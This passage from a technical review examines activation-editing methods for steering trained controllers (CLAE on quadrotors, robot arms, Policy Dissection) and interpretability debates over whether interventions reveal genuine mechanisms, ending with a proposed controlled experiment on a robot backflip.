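| CLAE | 0.086 |

Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction had almost no effect on the error. The improvement therefore comes from the edits, not from passing the activations through the SAE.

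Editing all 30 activations directly produced the largest error, and only 66.6% of these episodes were free of collisions. Every change that CLAE makes is, in principle, also a change to these 30 activations, so direct editing probably failed because a good edit is harder to learn when there are more numbers to choose and most combinations disrupt the flight. Restricting the edits to a few features makes the search easier.

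Fine-tuning helped, but much less than CLAE did. Das and colleagues present this as evidence that editing preserves skills that fine-tuning damages. If the fine-tuned policy kept its original inputs, it also had less information for forming a square than CLAE did. CLAE's steering network receives the positions and velocities of all three teammates relative to the aircraft, whereas the original policy observes only its two nearest neighbours, which might belong to the other group.

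### What the second reward contributed

The steering network learned camera avoidance, which Das and colleagues describe as "entirely new behavior", from the second reward. It also received nine measurements of the distance to the edge of the nearest camera's range. The experiment therefore shows only that the frozen policy's later layers can produce the necessary turns and changes of speed when they receive suitable activations. It cannot show that the policy had learned anything about cameras or had any tendency to avoid them.

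The version without offsets supports this interpretation. It edited the same features and used the same training reward, but reduced camera exposure by only 4%. Gains can only strengthen or weaken signals the policy already produces, whereas offsets can add a signal unrelated to the policy's own observations. The camera avoidance seems to depend on these added signals.

In the camera task, the steering network has no direct measurements of obstacles or other aircraft, so it relies on the frozen policy's activations for any information about them. The second reward also penalised collisions, but the steering network could not have learned to avoid a particular obstacle without that information. The high share of collision-free episodes suggests that the frozen policy's collision avoidance kept working during the edits.

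How much of the flying the steering network took over is less clear. For small edits, the change in the four rotor thrusts is approximately

Δ*u* ≈ *J* Δ*ℓ*

where Δ*ℓ* is the change in the selected features and *J* measures how each feature affects each thrust. If at least four of the features affect the thrusts independently, the steering network can produce any small change in thrust. It could then fly the aircraft round a camera much as a pilot would, using the frozen layers only to pass on its commands. Comparing the edited and unedited thrusts throughout a flight would show how often it overrules the frozen policy.

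The velocity task raises the same difficulty. The steering network receives the difference between the actual and required velocity at every step, so its accuracy may come mainly from this feedback. The same may have been true when an outside controller drove the ANYmal robot's yaw unit.

### Flights with real quadrotors

Das and colleagues also tested the formation task on four Crazyflies, which are small quadrotors with very limited computing power. They transferred the policy, the SAE and the steering network from simulation without further training. The aircraft ran all three on board 100 times a second and received the positions of the obstacles in advance. The group split up to pass an obstacle in the middle when its activations were not edited, but stayed together when they were.

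Das and colleagues confirm with example flights that the method can run on a real aircraft. They don't report how often the real aircraft kept their formation or collided, and they did not fly the camera task.

### An earlier method that made danger seem closer

In *Latent Activation Editing*, Das and colleagues tried to make the quadrotors collide less often. The reward already included avoiding collisions, so the aim was to make the policy better at it. Their idea was to replace the policy's activations with those it would normally have a moment later on the way to a crash. If the policy dodges in response to such activations, the edit should make it dodge earlier.

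They built the method in three steps.

1. They recorded activations during simulated flights and labelled them unsafe if a collision followed within 250 steps. They then trained a classifier to recognise unsafe activations.
2. They trained a small network with memory to predict, from a few recent activations, what the activations would be 10 steps later on a path to a collision.
3. During a flight, the program replaced the current activations with this prediction once the classifier had flagged three in a row. When the classifier judged the situation safe again, the policy continued unedited.

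Das and colleagues tested several kinds of edit on 2,600 configurations in which the unedited policy always had at least one collision.

| Edit | Total collisions | Flights without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,623 | 0 |
| Stored activations from earlier crashes | 2,678 | 1,307 |
| SAE features | 2,896 | 1,320 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 37,749 | 215 |
| Predicted activations, neighbours and obstacles only | 583 | 2,175 |
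| Predicted activations, whole layer | 67,951 | 128 |

The best version replaced only the activations that carry information about neighbours and obstacles. It prevented about 90% of the collisions and raised the average success rate from 0.58 to 0.64. Also replacing the activations about the aircraft's own motion led to about twelve times as many collisions as no editing. False information about its own motion can make an aircraft lose control, which is more dangerous than the early dodge that false information about an obstacle can cause. Predicting 30 steps ahead instead of 10 was also harmful, resulting in 60,547 collisions.

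The choice of configurations makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The simulator repeated each flight exactly, so a collision was certain without editing. Almost any small change to the flight path could turn some of these collisions into near misses, which could explain part of the improvement from the stored activations and the SAE. A random edit of similar size would have helped to measure this effect. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the fall to 583. Das and colleagues also report a similar pattern over ten runs with random noise, but show those results only in a graph.

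This experiment gives better evidence of what the frozen policy learned than CLAE's camera task does. The replacement activations imitate those the policy normally has before a collision. The editing network learned only to predict them, not to steer the aircraft, so the dodging has to come from the policy's later layers, where such activations seem to signal danger. Das and colleagues also tested this method on Crazyflies. In the flights they show, the unedited aircraft hit obstacles while crossing the room, and the edited ones reached their goals.

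SAE features gave weaker results in this study than they did later in CLAE. Das and colleagues applied standard steering to features related to unsafe flight and found that the results depended heavily on the settings. They suggest that information about danger is spread across many activations and mixed with information about the aircraft's own motion. CLAE may work better in such cases because its steering network can adjust several features together and learn from what happens next.

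### Robot arms trained by imitation

Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions, usually learn by imitating demonstrations. Like the chess network Maia, they are trained without a reward, so their behaviours can't be classed as rewarded or unrewarded. Experiments on them still show how some of the same interventions work in much larger networks.

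Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found units by their connection to words. Each unit in certain layers adds a fixed vector, scaled by its own activation, to the network's activations. They compared this vector with the model's vocabulary to see which words it makes more likely. They then set the activations of groups of units related to words such as "fast" or "up" to a constant.

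In simulation, "fast" units produced 27.73% more movement than "slow" units on average, but the effect varied widely with the settings. On a real arm, "low" units lowered the path and "slow" units reduced the predicted speed, while "high" and "fast" units had little effect. Häon and colleagues only calculated the slower movements, while the arm followed the model's unedited commands. They had trained the model on demonstrations at various heights and speeds, so neither behaviour was new to it.

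Overwriting such units with large values can make the robot fail at its task. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that setting them to a constant of 20 reduced average success from 71.37% to 27.37% when the researchers tried to raise the arm, and to 1.8% when they tried to speed it up. The constant did not raise the arm's average height in any of the four sets of tasks.

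When a controller trained by reinforcement learning made the edits, the robot's success rate was 73.88% for height and 76.12% for speed. But the controller hardly changed the height or speed it was meant to steer. Average speed changed by about 0.2 centimetres per second or less in every set of tasks, and average height never rose by more than a centimetre. The robot may have succeeded mainly because the edits were weak. The controller did better on a different benchmark, where average speed rose from 16.93 to 21.38 and the success rate from 40% to 48.9%.

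In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded activations from five vision-language-action models during one task and inserted them into the same model while it attempted another. In π0.5, the resulting movements resembled those of the recorded task more than those of the current one in 99.6% of the comparisons that were not close to a tie. The figure was 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA. The robot almost never completed the task it was attempting.

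Grant and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real arm. Copying made the arm perform the recorded task in 26 of 26 attempts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, while random edits of the same size did so in 1 of 48. When they moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 trials. They conclude that the model stores movements as paths to fixed coordinates.

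This conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. The researchers copied activations into layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer movement generator at every step, which is close to replaying the motor commands, as it was with the simulated rat's spin. A replay would miss an object that had been moved, regardless of how the model had originally found it. When no activations were copied, the arm went to the object's new position.

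Their SAE results also show that an accurate reconstruction can lose information that matters for control. When they averaged SAE features over the movements that π0.5 plans together, the reconstruction still captured over 95% of the variation in the activations, but the success rate was only 3%, compared with 81% when each movement had separate features. The quadrotor policy, by contrast, flew almost normally on its SAE's reconstruction.

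## What an evoked behaviour shows about the network

Das and colleagues trained camera avoidance, and Li and colleagues evoked a backflip. Neither behaviour earned points under the original reward, but that alone is weak evidence about what the frozen policies had learned. The behaviours could have come from at least five sources, and most of the published results are consistent with more than one.

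### Where the new behaviour could come from

The policy may contain a stored skill, meaning that its weights already encode the whole sequence of movements and the intervention only starts it. If so, the movement should continue even after a brief intervention ends. A stronger intervention should make the movement more likely without changing its form. The simulated rat's extra spin is a possible example, although its timing may have come from the replayed recording.

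A policy may instead compute a control variable, such as a heading or a target place, that its later layers act on. The intervention gives this variable an unusual value, and the rest of the network responds as it normally would. Small changes should then have small effects, and the agent should still adapt to its surroundings. The redirected maze agent, the lane-changing car and the Sokoban agent on its longer route all fit this description.

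A learned balance reflex could also turn a crude disturbance into an orderly movement. A walking policy constantly corrects tilts and slips, so it may recover from a disturbance that would otherwise knock the robot over. If so, the same disturbance should produce the movement equally well when it reaches the joints by another route, and a policy that recovers poorly should fall. The Walker's hop on one leg may arise this way.

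The behaviour could be an artefact of activations that never occur in normal running, such as the −20 that produced the car's braking command. Training did not prepare the later layers for such values, so their response may depend on chance details of the weights. If so, setting many other units to similar values should also have obvious effects, and these effects should differ between training seeds.

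Finally, the operator or a second training signal may supply the behaviour. In that case, the behaviour should depend on information the frozen policy never receives. The quadrotors' camera avoidance is the clearest example. Another is the A1 robot's route among the trees, which a person chose.

These explanations can combine. For example, a backflip could start with an unnatural push-off and end with a learned landing, with a person choosing when to release the units.

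### Can an edit use a pathway that the network doesn't?

When an edit produces the expected behaviour, it is tempting to conclude that the network normally uses the edited activations for that purpose. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that this can be a mistake. They studied a form of copying that transfers only one direction of activation space between runs. If *h* and *h*′ are the activations in the two runs and *v* is a vector of length 1, the edited activations are

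*h* + [(*h*′ − *h*) · *v*] *v*

Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units, whose activations for an input *x* are (*x*, 0, *x*). The output is twice the second activation plus the third, so it equals *x* and comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit is disconnected, because the output does not depend on it. The second is dormant, because its activation is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

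Suppose the input is 1 and we copy activations from a run with an input of 5. Copying the third unit changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Copying along a direction that mixes the first two units equally instead changes the original activations to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This second edit changes the output through the dormant second unit, which the network never uses. How far it moves that unit depends on how much the disconnected first unit differs between the two runs.

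Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2, an early language model. The model had to predict the next name in sentences that name two people and then repeat one of them, where the correct answer is the other person. The researchers trained a direction so that copying along it would reverse the model's preference. They then removed the part of the direction that the next layer ignores and copied along the rest. If the effect mostly disappeared, they took that as evidence of a dormant pathway.

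| Activations copied | Reduction in preference for the correct name | Predictions switched |
|---|---|---|
| One whole layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the main stream between layers | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying one direction within the layer removed almost half of the original preference, even though copying the whole layer slightly strengthened it. The direction in the main stream kept most of its effect, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as genuine.

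In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that such effects reflect how networks represent information and are not illusions. They applied the test to the three-unit network and found that the third unit, which Makelov and colleagues treat as genuine, also fails it. Without the ignored part, copying from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8.

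This figure depends on leaving the vector shortened after part of it is removed, as Wu and colleagues do in this calculation. The same arithmetic gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, so the test rates it above the genuine one. If we restore the vector's length, both directions give 5 and the apparent illusion disappears, although Wu and colleagues write that it would grow. Either way, the test does not pick out the genuine direction in this example.

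Wu and colleagues also regard a switch rate of 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that the preference measure can change a lot without affecting the prediction. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference halves but the model gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that networks often divide a job among several components, so three such effects together could switch the answer. In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues had trained a direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues objected that researchers should train on many examples and test on others.

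The reply weakens the test but doesn't explain why one direction had an effect that its whole layer didn't have. That difference is good evidence that GPT-2 doesn't normally use this direction to choose a name, but it doesn't count against the weaker claim that someone can influence GPT-2 through it.

### Activations outside the normal range

Even copying activations from one run into another can create combinations that never occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that two activations, plotted as a point, always lie within a circle of radius *r* centred on the origin. If we take the first activation from a run at (*r*, 0) and the second from a run at (0, *r*), the result is (*r*, *r*), which is about 1.41*r* from the centre and so outside the circle.

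They extend the proof to almost every shape except a box aligned with the axes, so the channels that Mini and colleagues copied between mazes may well have combined with the rest in this way.

Activations outside the normal range are harmless if they don't affect later layers. Grant, Han and colleagues call them "pernicious" if they activate a hidden pathway or change behaviour in ways the experiment doesn't reveal. These authors stress that the harm depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

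Distance from normal activations is a poor guide to which kind has occurred. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test sentence, but an intervention could activate them. The researchers could then switch the pathways off to check which successful interventions had relied on them.

They then tested whether several measures could identify these interventions. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about "he" and "she", and at most 0.62 on another task. On the pronoun task, interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to normal activations than the others.

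Liu and Chen proposed a different test. They repeat the intervention while keeping each later unit within the range it has in normal runs with the same answer. If *D* is the model's preference for the new answer and *D_c* is the preference that remains under this restriction, the share of a typical preference that depends on abnormal activity is

max(0, *D* − *D_c*) / typical |*D*|

For example, if the typical preference is 4 and the restriction reduces it from 3 to 1, the result is 0.5. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual units outside their normal ranges, which is what it is designed to detect. When every unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was abnormal, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. More elaborate versions of the test did better in some cases but not all.

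The most worrying result comes from edits that researchers optimise for an effect. Liu and Chen trained directions on models with planted pathways, much as Makelov and colleagues had trained theirs on GPT-2. When the planted pathways pushed individual units out of range, 81% to 100% of the successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those pathways. Such reliance was rare in unmodified models, affecting at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models. The exception was one setting with Qwen2.5-7B, where it affected about 30% of successes after the researchers had excluded the direction the model normally uses.

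### How far the argument applies to controllers

The trick in the three-unit network requires a direction that mixes units. Policy Dissection overwrites individual units with values that don't come from another run, so the trick cannot occur there in the same form. The driving policy's network also has less room for disconnected directions. GPT-2's layer passes 3,072 activations to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on those outputs. The driving policy's first hidden layer passes 256 activations to another 256 units, so it may have no such directions.

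The broader concern about abnormal activations applies more strongly to Policy Dissection than to many language-model experiments, because the values it sets can be so large. This concern is also hard to check. The driving policy's second-layer units cannot leave their normal range whatever happens in the first layer, so the −20 could push many of them to values that each sometimes takes but that never occur together. Liu and Chen's basic test is least reliable in this situation.

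The steering vectors of Poupart and colleagues are less exposed. They calculate each vector from the gradient of the action probabilities. If the next layer multiplies the activations by *W*, this gradient has the form *W*ᵀ*q* for some vector *q*. For any direction *δ* that the next layer ignores, *Wδ* = 0, so

*δ* · *W*ᵀ*q* = (*Wδ*) · *q* = 0

The vector therefore has no disconnected part. A ReLU unit that outputs zero throughout the recorded runs also has a gradient of zero, so it contributes nothing to the vector. A strong edit could still activate such a unit by accident, but the method doesn't search for inactive units.

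CLAE, by contrast, rewards any edit that works, whether or not the frozen policy normally uses the resulting activity. Limits on the gains and offsets make extreme edits less likely but don't exclude unusual combinations.

A robot must make many suitable corrections to stay upright for several seconds, whereas a language model can switch one word by accident. An orderly movement is therefore better evidence of learned control somewhere in the system than a switched word is, but it doesn't show that the edited unit normally has the role its label suggests.

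A "wrong mechanism" has no obvious meaning for the backflip, because Cassie presumably never flips in normal running. Liu and Chen's test needs normal runs with the same outcome for comparison. A researcher could apply it to braking or turning, but would have to compare the backflip with the range of activity during walking and recovery from shoves.

### Controls that separate the explanations

**Random units** show whether the choice of unit matters. For a fair comparison, the disturbances must be of similar size, and using the same value in each unit doesn't guarantee this. If a unit's activation changes from *z* to *u* and its outgoing weights form the vector *w*, the change in the next layer's inputs has size

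|*u* − *z*| × |*w*|

A change of 20 in a unit whose weights have length 0.5 therefore matches a change of 5 in a unit whose weights have length 2. Poupart and colleagues chose the strength of their random direction separately, so that direction had a fair chance to work.

Testing a few random units is not enough, because it can miss the ones with large effects. In one swing-up agent, Meyes and colleagues found that switching off units 100 to 119 or 270 to 289, out of 400 in the first layer, made the agent fail. Switching off most other blocks of the same size did little harm, so a test of only three blocks could easily have missed both.

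Changing the actions directly, instead of the internal units, tests whether the layers after the edit contribute anything. Das and colleagues trained a network to correct the rotor thrusts directly, with the same reward, inputs and amount of training as CLAE. Its velocity error was 0.269 metres per second and its formation error was 0.247, both about three times as large as CLAE's. In the velocity task, the aircraft also ended an average of 3.17 metres from their goals. This suggests that the frozen layers make useful manoeuvres easier to learn, although the limit on the size of the corrections may explain part of the difference.

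The grid-world experiment by Poupart and colleagues would probably fail this test. Adding 1.6 to the policy's score for "up" would multiply the odds of "up" over "down" by about 5 everywhere, without changing the hidden units. Their vector had roughly the same effect.

Testing the edit on an untrained network shows how much it can do without learned weights. Das and colleagues trained a new policy on the formation reward for as long as they trained CLAE, but the new policy never learned to fly without collisions. CLAE therefore relied heavily on the trained policy. A stricter control would be to freeze a network with random weights and train only the edits.

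Testing a range of manipulation strengths can distinguish a control variable, whose effects should be graded from normal values upwards, from an artefact that appears only at extreme values. Reporting only the most effective strength hides this difference.

Testing a policy in new situations is different from retraining it from a new seed. Das and colleagues used 1,000 random seeds to generate rooms, and Poupart and colleagues used several seeds to fit their vectors. Neither study shows what would happen if someone retrained the original policy from a new seed.

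Researchers need to report **success rates and damage** together, using definitions they fix before looking at the results. For example, a version of CLAE with offsets but no gains reduced camera exposure to 1,261, almost as much as the full method did, but only 45.8% of its flights were collision-free.

The table compares the main experiments. A dash means that they do not include the control.

| Control | Policy Dissection | Maze agent | Sokoban agent | Policy gradient steering | CLAE |
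|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random units or directions | – | For copying and vectors | Yes | Yes | – |
| Push on the actions | Partly, a person steers the car | – | – | – | Yes |
| Untrained frozen network | – | – | – | – | – |
| Range of strengths | For tuning only | Mainly for tuning | Yes | Yes | – |
| New situations | Driving and forest tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other trained networks | Driving only | Cheese vector only | Yes | Chess and football | – |
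| Success rate | Driving only | Path score instead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Damage to the original task | Driving only | – | Agent must solve the level | Path length, goal difference | Collisions, arrival at goals |

The Sokoban result best supports a claim about what the network represents, because Bush and colleagues used random vectors as a control and a demanding definition of success. The Cassie backflip result lacks both.

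### An experiment for Cassie's backflip

The backflip needs a push-off and a landing, which may have different origins, so an experiment should score them separately. The push-off could count as successful if both feet leave the ground and the body then rotates 360 degrees backwards. The landing could count as successful if only the feet touch the ground and the robot is walking at its commanded speed again within five seconds.

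Researchers would train ten Cassie policies with different seeds and run the matching procedure on each. They would tune each recipe with the same number of trials. They would then fix the strengths and release time and make 200 attempts from new points in the robot's stride. If 60% of the attempts succeeded, the standard error for one policy would be about 3.5 percentage points.

They would then change one thing at a time:

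1. Drive 100 random sets of three units, with matched disturbances and the same number of tuning trials. If none produced a flip, the true share of such sets that can do so would probably be below 3%.
2. Record how driving the matched units changes the joint targets during the push-off, then add those changes directly to the output of the unedited policy.
3. Release the units halfway through the push-off.
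4. Raise the strength in small steps, starting within the units' normal range.
5. Keep all later units within the ranges they have during walking and recovery from shoves.
6. Repeat the experiment on policies trained without shoves.

| Explanation | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|
| Stored skill | The robot completes the flip after an early release. Adding the recorded push-off to the joint targets produces fewer landings than driving the units. |
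| Control variable | Height and pitch grow steadily with strength, beginning at normal values. Random units rarely produce a flip. |
| Balance reflex | The recorded push-off leads to as many landings as driving the units. Policies trained without shoves take off as often but fall more. |
| Abnormal activations | Random units produce flips nearly as often as matched ones. Keeping later units within their normal ranges prevents the flip. |
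| Operator | Flips become rare once the release time is fixed. With enough tuning, simple pushes on the joints work as well as any units. |

An untrained network would be less informative here than in other experiments because it could not keep Cassie standing. Researchers could hold the robot upright until the push-off and count only the rotations. If the rotations were common, training would have contributed little to the push-off.

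A stored backflip seems the least likely of the five explanations. Training probably penalised flipping, and Cassie kept flipping until a person released the units, which looks more like the effect of a sustained push than of a triggered sequence. It is more plausible that a person tuned and timed a push-off and Cassie then performed a learned recovery, but the video cannot show whether the push-off came from meaningful control variables or from abnormal activations. Li and colleagues released their trained controllers, so other researchers could run the first five tests on the original Cassie policy.
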